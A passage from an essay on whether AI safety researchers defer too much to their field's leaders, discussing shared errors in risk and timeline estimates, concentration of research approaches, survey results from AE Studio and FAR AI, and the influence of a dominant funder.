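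A shared error in these estimates doesn't always lead to a bad decision. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk by a tenth. It would lower a risk of 14 per cent by 1.4 percentage points and a risk of 50 per cent by 5 points, and many people would support the rule in either case. Errors about timelines can matter more, because a research programme that needs 15 years is a poor choice if AGI is five years away. The community can improve both kinds of estimate with fairly little effort by asking people for their independent impressions, looking for people who disagree, and comparing its forecasts with those of outsiders.

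Asking people for their honest opinions can help correct estimates of risk, but it can't replace research that nobody has done. If everyone spends ten years on the approach that the leaders favour and it fails, nobody will know what another approach would have found. Concentration is therefore likely to do more lasting harm to the choice of research than to estimates of risk.

Some evidence suggests that the field's research is too concentrated. Researchers surveyed by AE Studio generally thought that current work did not cover the range of plausible approaches well and was not on course to solve alignment. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what AI models can and will do, and interpretability, which tries to explain how models work inside. They were least enthusiastic about theory. AE Studio takes the results as support for neglected approaches, but it pursues such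 approaches itself. Even if nobody deferred to anyone, a small field would leave gaps because it had too few people.

Researchers may also move in the same direction because the world has changed. In FAR AI's interviews, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended MIRI's early theoretical work, saying that there were no highly capable general models to experiment on at the time. Now that there are, he thinks the best work is experimental. If most researchers reached that conclusion independently, their agreement would look much like deference.

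Even so, the whole field could be wrong at once. Daniel Filan, another expert FAR AI interviewed, recalled that when DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo was the latest breakthrough, many people expected the first general AI to resemble it. Later they expected it to resemble a language model, and he thought they might be making the same mistake. The field would be safer if a few people always prepared for something other than the latest success.

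The field's early consensus about policy did not last. Three of FAR AI's experts said that the field had long underestimated what it could achieve through governments and the public. In 2026, 58 of the leaders surveyed chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy were among their top choices, while only 15 per cent chose technical safety research. These findings don't show whether people changed their views as soon as they should have, or whether they are now following a new fashion.

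Researchers can accept their leaders' judgment and still work on different approaches. Someone can agree that an approach has only a 5 per cent chance of working but pursue it because hundreds of others are already working on the favourite. In the example of the ten chemists, most of the gain came from the first one who switched methods. But a researcher who pursues an unlikely approach needs a salary. If one foundation supplies more than half the money, its willingness to pay for approaches it doubts may matter more than how independently researchers form their opinions.
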